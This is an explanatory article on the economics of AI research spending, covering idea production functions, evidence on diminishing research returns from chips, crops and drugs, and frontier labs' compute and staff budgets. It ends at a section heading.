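# How much frontier AI capability extra research spending buys

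## What does it mean to buy AI capability with research spending?

The United States has seven to nine times as much computing power for AI as China, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) and Avi Parrack in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Yet both writers put American AI models only months ahead of Chinese ones.

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. A few companies compete to build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and Moonshot and DeepSeek on the Chinese side. A lab trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well and, later, completes tasks well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Researchers measure a stock of compute in chips and the compute used in a training run in arithmetic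 operations. Labs also pay for research that makes the next model better than the last. Economists have long studied how much each extra dollar of research improves crops, medicines and computer chips, and much of their method can be used to study the same question for AI.

### From money to a capability score

A lab spends money on chips, staff and data, but uses only some of its chips for research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI and its inputs, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and half to run its products for users. OpenAI uses the research half to train the models it releases, run experiments and, increasingly, run AI assistants that write code for its researchers.

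Economists combine researchers, experiments and AI assistants into one quantity, research effort. They measure how much each input counts by its elasticity, the percentage change in research effort when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. For example, if salaries take a third of research spending, ten percent more researchers with the same chips add a little over three percent to research effort.

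Research spending and effort can grow at different rates. When a whole industry bids for the same few hundred specialists, part of a bigger budget goes into higher pay, and the next person hired may be less productive than the average person already there. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives both as reasons why doubling spending need not double the real input. The usual adjustment is to subtract the rise in prices from the rise in spending, but AI research has no ready-made price index, and the cost of a unit of compute falls fast while wages do not.

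Research produces better algorithms, meaning better ways to design and train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so a threefold gain cuts the compute needed to a third. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

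Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that doubles the size of its training run and triples the efficiency of its algorithms has six times the effective compute, and a proportional gain in either factor counts the same. A model's test score rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tripling adds about the same number of points. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, that is about seven points on the index described below.

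This chain has two weaknesses. First, researchers seldom observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually infer it from the part of a capability gain that growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures also distorts the efficiency figures. Second, the multiplication is a simplification, because many algorithmic improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once a lab lacks the compute to exploit them. In that case, a lab with few chips could have the same algorithms as a richer rival and still get less out of them.

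Data can raise capability directly, alongside effective compute, and one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model includes it that way. But there are almost no estimates of what labs spend on data, so most calculations leave it out or count better data as an algorithmic improvement.

### Why the second billion buys less than the first

Research has diminishing returns for two reasons. The first is duplication, which depends on how much effort a lab applies at one time. If a lab doubles its staff overnight, some of the new people will repeat experiments that others are already running, or wait for results that nobody can speed up. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The second is that ideas get harder to find as the field advances. Researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first, so a given team makes slower proportional progress when the algorithms are already good.

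Economists put both into one formula, the idea production function, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and its growth rate is its proportional increase per year.
- R is research effort.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) measures duplication. It is the elasticity of the pace of progress to research effort. At λ = 1 doubled effort doubles the pace; at λ = 0 extra effort adds nothing.
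- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A rises by one percent, the growth rate falls by about β percent. At β = 0 ideas never get harder.

If λ = 0.5, a lab that doubles its research effort immediately multiplies its pace of progress by 2^0.5, or 1.41. To double the pace, it must quadruple the effort. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, has a default of λ = 0.4 for software research, so doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only 1.32.

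The faster pace does not last, because quicker progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and the growth rate falls back. The growth rate holds steady only when rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio, called the returns to research and written r, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of effort. *GATE* sets λ to 0.4 and β to 0.32 by default, so r is 1.25.

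If r = 1, a lab that triples its research effort every year also triples its algorithmic efficiency every year. If it holds its effort constant, progress continues but slows. In the table, both cases start with an efficiency of 1, growing fast enough to triple in a year, and λ and β are both 0.5.

| Years elapsed | Efficiency if effort triples every year | Efficiency if effort stays flat |
|---|---|---|
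| 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 14.0 |

In its fifth year, the lab with flat effort improves its algorithms by 37 percent, compared with 200 percent for the other lab. Its researchers are as good and work as hard as before, but the remaining problems are harder. A team of constant size would sustain steady exponential growth only if β = 0, as some early growth theory assumed.

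λ determines how much extra spending speeds up a lab's progress this year, and r determines how far ahead of its old path the lab ends up. A one-off doubling of effort eventually makes a lab's algorithms 2^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but the growth rate returns to its previous level. For efficiency to grow permanently faster, the lab's effort has to grow permanently faster too.

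The hard part is getting the numbers, and Erdil and colleagues point out that nobody is sure which input to count. For a chess program, one could count only the few people who write it or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base. The count may also miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and growth in the compute available for experiments. They find that in many practical cases, no measure of input explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

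### Scores, gaps and leads

To compare models, one also needs a measure of capability. The usual tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts a benchmark's useful life at one to three years, after which the best models score close to full marks and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale that stays useful for longer than any of them. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the models that have results on several. A model earns a high score by doing well on the hard ones, much as in an IQ test.

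ECI scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. In principle, a ten-point difference represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, with an ECI of 142, got 78 percent on a practice version of an American school mathematics contest and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

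Like any index built on benchmarks, the ECI can overstate the capability of a model whose developer trained it with those tests in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. ECI scores may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. This matters for comparisons between countries, since Chinese labs release many of their strongest models with open weights.

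A capability gap is the difference between two models' scores at one date. A lead is the time a follower takes to reach the leader's current level. The lead that a given gap represents depends on how fast the frontier advances. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data, about five points below the best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. A model first passed 157.3 on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind.

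Dividing the gap by the rate of progress gives the same answer. The best scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, so a five-point gap is a lead of a little over four months. The earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would have been a lead of about ten months. A leader can therefore keep the same gap in points and lose more than half its lead in months because everyone is improving faster. These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of between about seven months and under three.

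The idea production function gives a rough expectation to compare with such figures. Suppose a leader has nine times the research effort and nine times the training compute of a follower, both labs triple both quantities every year, and neither learns anything from the other. In two years the follower will have the leader's current resources. On the steady growth path, algorithmic efficiency depends only on research effort, so the follower will also have the leader's current algorithms, and the lead is two years. This holds for any value of r, because a lower r shrinks the leader's algorithmic advantage but slows both labs' algorithmic progress in the same proportion.

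Diminishing returns alone, then, cannot explain why a long-standing ninefold advantage gives a lead of only a few months. The leader's advantage in research effort may be smaller or more recent than the national chip count suggests, or the follower may be getting some of the leader's ideas without paying for the research behind them.

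## What happened when other fields spent more on research?

Chip makers, plant breeders and drug companies have multiplied their research effort since the 1970s, and economists have recorded the results. These records show how strongly returns diminish in practice, and that extra research can bring a whole field a very different return than it brings one company within it. That difference matters when one AI lab outspends another.

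The fullest set of records is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, started a long debate.

### How to count ideas and researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and a decade later the same 2 percent takes 2,000 researchers, research productivity has halved. They count an idea as anything that improves the technology by a given percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. In the idea production function, this means assuming λ = 1 (no duplication) and treating any fall in research productivity as a sign that β is above zero.

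Companies publish research budgets more often than headcounts. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, with all figures adjusted for inflation. The industry has 1,000 "effective" researchers in both years, even if half the money goes to equipment. Someone who adjusted only for inflation would conclude that research had quadrupled. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less able recruits, as long as they earn less.

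### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace stayed roughly constant between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end. Other choices of which spending to count give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, which is a poor measure of the field's effort because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

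Bloom and colleagues compare crop yields on American farms with public and private spending on plant research. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. Between 1969 and 2009, the effective number of researchers working on better seed rose 23-fold for both corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, effort grew much less, and research productivity rose slightly for cotton, the only increase among their results for chips, crops and medicine.

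Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, not a steady percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in absolute gains. Research effort at American drug companies rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number of new drugs approved each year rose far less. Approvals per effective researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of their starting level. Clancy cites work by Scannell that shows the same decline per dollar, along with a fall in the financial return on health research.

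A count of drug approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also estimate the years of life saved by falling death rates for each disease. They measure research effort by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per published trial in 1985 to just over one by 2006. But the ratio had risen steeply between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder to find.

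To see whether these cases are typical, Bloom and colleagues studied companies on American stock markets, using growth in sales, market value or staff as a rough measure of the ideas a company has produced. Research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average, so after 30 years the same growth took 15 times as much research effort. Among the 469 companies they could follow for three decades, 12 percent became more productive at research. They left out decades in which a company shrank, which could have biased the result, but research productivity still fell at least sixfold over three decades when they included those companies. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern among companies in China and Germany.

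"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also finds that research effort in the American economy as a whole rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth (the part of economic growth that more workers and machines cannot account for) slowed somewhat. Research productivity, meaning productivity growth per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

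The table uses Bloom and colleagues' figures. For the two crops, it counts only research on seeds. The last column is the returns to research, r, which equals 1/β when λ = 1. Bloom and colleagues give no β for drugs because the count of approvals is not a growth rate.

| What grew | Rise in research effort | Years for research productivity to halve | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
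| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 11 | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 20 | – | – |
| Sales of listed companies, over three decades | 4-fold | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 13 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Research productivity halved faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips have by far the highest r. Over 43 years, transistor density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Productivity fell quickly because the industry added so many researchers and advanced so far. Ideas got harder to find only slowly relative to that progress. So a fast fall in output per researcher isn't evidence that extra research spending buys little.

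### Is steady exponential growth a fair test?

Critics of these results mostly accept the data but dispute the interpretation. Some argue that exponential growth is an arbitrary benchmark. Clancy gives the example of corn. Between about 1980 and 2008, American farmers' yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150, with roughly constant research effort. Bloom and colleagues' standard counts this as a fall in research productivity, because annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, while the critics' standard counts research productivity as unchanged, because the same effort still added the same number of bushels.

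Bloom and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They use the benchmark because, in the standard models, living standards grow by a constant percentage only if technology does. The medical results also support them, since those count absolute gains and still show a decline. An absolute standard also makes little sense for some technologies. If chip designers had added the same number of transistors every two years as they did in the first two, a chip in 2014 would have had about 22 times as many as one in 1971. It actually had about three million times as many.

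For AI, the choice matters less than it seems. ECI scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so gaining a constant number of points per year means effective compute grows by a roughly constant percentage. A lab that gained the same number of points every year, while its research effort and the size of its training runs stayed constant, would pass both tests.

Guzey and Rischel, in a 2021 critique that Clancy summarises, object to the focus on single technologies. They argue that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology, as when engineers built cars instead of breeding faster horses. Each technology could then run into diminishing returns while research as a whole stayed as productive as ever. But the wider measures should pick up new kinds of technology, and all three show falling research productivity. Cancer death rates reflect every new type of treatment,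 a company's sales include products that did not exist ten years earlier, and national productivity covers the whole economy. However, these measures also reflect changes unrelated to technology. A company can raise its sales by entering a new country, and Clancy cites work by Vollrath that attributes part of America's productivity slowdown to people spending more on services and moving house less.

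### Research that takes decades to pay off

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, argue that Bloom and colleagues measure the effects of research over too short a period. Bloom and colleagues compare research effort with growth in the same period or, for crops, the following five years. Breeders can take decades to develop a new variety and get it onto most farms, and varieties lose their value as pests adapt and better ones arrive. Agricultural economists therefore usually add up past research into a stock of knowledge, in which each year's spending reaches its full effect after many years and has no effect after 35 to 50. Alston and Pardey show that American farm productivity follows this stock much more closely than it follows current spending.

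American farmers adopted about eight new wheat varieties a year in the mid-1950s and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. Since 1970 the number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed near 200. The number of new varieties per dollar of accumulated research fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and then rose.

Wheat yields, however, kept rising by roughly the same amount each year, so the growing number of new varieties brought smaller and smaller percentage gains. Some of the new varieties only kept yields from falling as pests and climate changed. Using their own data, Alston and Pardey also find that productivity growth per unit of research in the US economy fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, but they reject the inference that researchers have become worse at finding ideas.

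Their preferred models also depend more on rising effort than the one they criticise. If knowledge wears out and research spending stays constant, new knowledge eventually only replaces what is lost, and productivity stops growing. In Bloom and colleagues' version, growth keeps slowing under constant effort but never stops.

### Finding ideas and profiting from them

Newer work studies two steps separately, how research produces ideas and how ideas raise output. Bloom and colleagues mostly observe research and output, so a problem turning ideas into output looks like a shortage of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents to measure ideas. It links American patents to census records covering almost every private employer in the country from 1977 to 2021.

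Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. The rise would have been larger if spending had been adjusted for wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, because wages grew faster than prices. Citations from other companies per research dollar also rose. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, surged per dollar with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back but stayed above their starting level. Among publicly traded companies alone, patents per dollar fell, so Bloom and colleagues' company data may make the trend look worse than it was. Manufacturers received more than 70 percent of patents in the 1970s and about 30 percent by the 2010s, and much of the newer activity is in firms that the stock-market data miss.

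Fort and colleagues also find that companies that added patents faster increased their sales per worker faster, and that this link did not weaken over four decades. The growth that companies achieved apart from their own patents did decline. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the decline to markets, where efficient companies no longer win customers from inefficient ones as readily as they did, so good ideas do less for the economy.

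This seriously challenges the figures for the whole economy and for companies, where some of the decline may come from how markets work. It matters less for chips, because the number of transistors on a leading chip doesn't depend on which company has the most customers. Patents also differ from ideas as Bloom and colleagues count them, because a patent doesn't have to improve a technology by a fixed percentage. Chip makers could file more patents per dollar and still need 18 times the effort to double density. Fort and colleagues do find a decline, though in only two of their 18 tests. In the one that uses the most conventional measures of both research and ideas, the number of patents granted to the average company falls over time after allowing for changes in research spending.

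Science as a whole shows a similar pattern. Clancy reports that papers per author held steady for most of the twentieth century, but the share of science Nobel Prizes awarded for work from the previous 20 years fell from nearly 90 percent before the 1970s to about 50 percent. Researchers have kept up their output of papers, patents and wheat varieties, but each item seems to improve the final measure by a smaller percentage.

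Clancy finds few exceptions to the rule that steady percentage progress takes ever more effort, but he leaves the cause open. Good ideas may run out, or research institutions may have got worse. Other researchers have blamed the ageing of the scientific workforce, companies doing less basic science, and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. Of these explanations, only good ideas running out gives much reason to expect the same decline in research productivity in a young industry with different institutions.

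### One company against its rivals

Most of this evidence concerns r, the long-run return when an entire field's effort grows for decades. How much a sudden increase in spending speeds up progress depends on λ, which is hard to estimate from the same records. When Bloom and colleagues redo their calculations with λ = 0.75, research productivity in chips falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8, so β is a quarter lower. But r, which is λ divided by β, stays at about 5. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower when a field doubles its research in a single year than when research grows gradually.

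Fort and colleagues come closer to the situation of one spender. They compare each company with itself over time, after removing changes common to all companies, to estimate how many more patents it gets when its research grows. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, which means a company that doubled its research would have received 20 percent more patents at the start of the period and 39 percent more at the end. They measure research as a running total of past spending, depreciated by 15 percent a year, so doubling it takes a sustained increase in spending, not one large budget. The estimates don't prove cause and effect either, since a promising discovery might lead a company both to spend more and to file more patents.

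The equation behind these estimates gives a useful way to compare two companies:

new patents = δ · R^η · A^(1−β)

Here R is the company's own research, η (eta) is the elasticity just described, δ (delta) is a constant, and A is the stock of ideas that all companies share. Dividing one company's output by another's in the same year cancels A and leaves a ratio of (R₁/R₂)^η. Ideas are equally hard to find for both companies, so β has no effect on the gap. With η between 0.26 and 0.48, a company with nine times its rival's research would produce 1.8 to 2.9 times as many patents.

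This result is the closest one here to the case of one AI lab outspending another, but the match is loose because it extrapolates from changes within companies to differences between them and counts patents instead of capability. It also assumes a shared A, whereas the earlier two-year lead came from assuming that neither lab learned anything from the other. Real labs are somewhere in between. If r is high for the field, the frontier will move a long way if everyone spends more. How far a lab gets ahead of its rivals through its own spending depends on η and on how much of A it shares.

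Economists also distinguish the private return on research, which is the gain to one company, from the social return, which is the gain to everyone. Spillovers raise the social return above the private one because rivals learn from research they did not pay for. But if a company's better product mainly takes customers from a rival, the company gains more than society does. Sales growth, which Bloom and colleagues use for companies, mixes the two effects.

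A company's returns on research can rise even while its field's research productivity falls. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that an extra dollar of research raised a company's output by much more at the end of the period than at the start. They also found that research results became obsolete sooner and that technological rivalry grew sharply. A company in such an industry has good reason to spend heavily, but the advantage it buys doesn't last as long.

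Studies of public farm research come closer to measuring the social return, since they relate spending to the productivity of all farms. Alston and Pardey cite a review of 492 studies of agricultural research, which found that recent returns were as high as earlier ones. Returns can stay high even as research productivity falls by Bloom and colleagues' definition, because a one percent improvement is worth more when the harvest is bigger.

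### What carries over to AI

The chip industry is the most encouraging precedent for AI developers. Its research effort rose 18-fold over four decades while its pace of progress held steady, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell to an eighteenth. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying because better chips were useful in many other industries. AI could attract money for the same reason. Judging by these precedents, a lab that keeps its research effort constant should expect its progress to slow, since almost no field has sustained exponential growth that way.

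Research effort can grow faster in AI than in these fields. The chip industry took 43 years to multiply its effort by 18, while a lab that tripled its effort every year would do it in less than three. Duplicated work and talent shortages matter far more at that speed, and the chip record contains no information about them. AI developers also learn sooner than wheat breeders whether an idea works, so Alston and Pardey's objection about timing is weaker for AI.

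Wages are also a poor basis for measuring AI research effort. Alston and Pardey warn against treating research spending divided by pay as a count of researchers, since labour is only one input. Because compute gets cheaper while salaries rise, dividing an AI lab's budget by salaries would understate the growth of its real research effort and make its research look more productive than it is.

AI's youth as a field could also matter. Cancer research became more productive for about a decade, then less productive, and breakthrough patents came in a burst when computing was opening up new areas of invention. If AI is in a similar early phase, its record so far would overstate what later spending will buy.

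The largest obstacle to borrowing a number from another field is that r varies so much between fields. If r were 5, as found for chips, a lab that permanently doubled its research effort would eventually have algorithms 32 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had. They would be 10 percent more efficient if r were 0.14, as found for corn, and 2.4 times as efficient if r were 1.25, *GATE*'s default for AI software.

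## What does an AI lab's research money buy?

Those multiples describe the effect of doubling research effort, but a lab sets its budget in dollars. How much research effort that budget buys depends on how the lab divides it between staff and chips, and on what each costs.

### Where the money goes

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compares the two companies with Anthropic. The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections. The figures are in millions of dollars.

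| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Research compute is the largest research expense at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. Pay makes up about 25 percent of combined spending on pay and research compute at MiniMax, about 28 percent at Z.ai, and at most 41 percent at Anthropic. Researchers' share is lower, because the pay figures also include salespeople and managers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

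If MiniMax and Z.ai divide their budgets well, the shares that go to compute and staff in their accounts imply that 10% more compute would add about 7% to research effort, and 10% more staff would add less than 3%.

Rapid sales growth has not crowded out research at Anthropic. The company spent about 40 percent of its compute budget on serving customers in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

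Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6 percent, went to these runs. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest is experiment compute, which labs use for trial runs at various sizes, models they never release, and synthetic data (training material written by other AI models).

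The two Chinese companies' accounts give total spending on research compute but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu estimate that cost from the number of arithmetic operations in each run. They assume that the chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their theoretical speed during most of the training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Those two ranges alone make the highest estimate nearly five times the lowest. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training costs. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research compute spending that goes to final runs falls to about 12 percent.

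Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to devote a larger share of spending to final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, so three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The evidence is stronger that final runs account for a small share of spending. Their share of computation is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or fix failures.

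A lab that spends a small share of its research compute on final training runs can make those runs much larger with a modest cut to its experiments. Raising the share from 10 percent to 30 percent, for example, would triple the compute for final runs and cut the compute for experiments by 22 percent. The lab's next model would benefit immediately, but the loss of experiments would slow its algorithmic progress over the following years. Two labs with the same research budget can therefore release models of different strength at a given date because they divide it differently between final runs and experiments.

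Spending on data and AI assistants is the hardest part of the budget to track. The cost of generating synthetic data counts as research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no figures for what labs pay outside data suppliers. They found none for the cost of AI assistants, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

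### Why a gap in dollars is not a gap in inputs

In *GATE*, one percent more spending yields about 0.35 percent more labour input, because part of the extra money goes to higher pay. At that rate, doubling the budget buys 27 percent more labour, and nine times the budget buys a little over twice as much.

Under this assumption, doubling research spending speeds up algorithmic progress by only 10 percent, compared with 32 percent for doubling research labour. The 10 percent comes from an exponent of 0.14, which *GATE* gets by multiplying 0.35 by its default λ of 0.4 for research labour.

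*GATE* gives no source or calculation for the 0.35, and its range runs from 0.25 to 1. Its range for λ is just as wide. Doubling spending speeds up progress by 4 percent if both values are at the low end of their ranges, and doubles the pace if both are at the high end. The model also treats researchers as almost the only input to software research. It starts from roughly 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year worldwide, about what OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024.

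Hiring records suggest that an elasticity of 0.35 is too low for individual labs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At 0.35, doubling staff would require seven times the pay budget, and tripling it would require 23 times. Labs did not raise pay budgets that fast year after year. Anthropic's entire spending in 2025 was under $10 billion. Part of the difference may be that later hires are less productive, which *GATE*'s labour input might allow for but a headcount does not.

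A single lab can also hire from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Two labs that recruit in the same market at the same time pay similar salaries, so the ratio of their staff sizes should be fairly close to the ratio of their pay budgets. The 0.35 figure fits better when the whole field expands, or when one lab tries to grow very quickly and has to attract people who already have good jobs.

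Chip supply follows a similar pattern, with longer delays. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a lab's wait. A lab can rent up to about $30 million worth almost at once, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Larger amounts require new data centres, which take one to two years to build at the $3 billion scale and two to three years at $10 billion to $30 billion, including the power supply. If demand reaches $300 billion, chip makers need new factories, which take four to five years.

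These are typical times, and money can shorten some of them. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But building faster costs more, and *GATE* assumes by default that the extra cost of expanding compute rises with the fourth power of the pace of investment. It also assumes that existing compute loses about 30 percent of its value each year as chips fail or become obsolete, so a lab has to spend heavily just to keep what it has.

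Anthropic's finances show that it has raised and committed money faster than it has received computing hardware. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026, still held $131 billion, and had committed to buy about $800 billion of compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments equal about 20 years of spending at that rate, and most of the chips have yet to arrive. The unspent cash is weaker evidence of a compute shortage, because Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

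Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of compute. Spending has not slowed at Anthropic or OpenAI. It grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023, and about threefold a year at OpenAI. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A rich lab can increase its compute faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the chips and leaving other buyers a smaller one, but the industry as a whole can't.

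A lab's research effort can grow faster than its budget if compute gets cheaper, even when researchers' pay is soaring. Suppose a lab triples its spending on both staff and compute. If salaries rise by half, it can employ twice as many people, and if the price of a unit of compute halves, it gets six times as much compute. With a third of the budget going to staff, its research effort rises about fourfold.

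Comparing labs across countries is harder still, because they pay different prices. A Chinese lab with a ninth of an American lab's budget in dollars might have more than a ninth as many researchers if local salaries are lower, but less than a ninth as much compute if export controls make advanced chips scarce or expensive.

### Can chips replace researchers?

A lab that can't get more of one input may still be able to buy more of another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to compute, and a lab wants the same amount of research as cheaply as possible. It will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 2, and about 5 percent more if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, as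 each lorry needs one driver.

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When inputs are complements, a shortage of one can be a bottleneck. The table shows the factor by which a lab's research effort would rise if it had nine times as much of one input and the same amount of the other. The calculation uses the standard constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula for a lab that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and a third on staff.

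| σ | Nine times the compute, same staff | Nine times the staff, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If σ is high, a ninefold compute advantage could give American labs more than five times the research effort of Chinese labs with equally good staff. If σ is 0.5, American labs would have about 2.5 times the research effort, and never more than 3 times, however many chips they had.

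Earlier work established that AI research relies heavily on compute. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks. They recorded each model's compute use and performance, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publication records. They concluded that a company doing this kind of research in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. In 2020, American universities spent about 6 percent of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software, and about 15 percent of their physics research budgets.

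These results explain why labs now spend so much on chips. They don't show what happens when chips run short, because Besiroglu and colleagues use a growth model that fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, at 1. The team reports that its findings hold under other values of σ, so the vision data don't show whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements.

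### Two estimates from the same data

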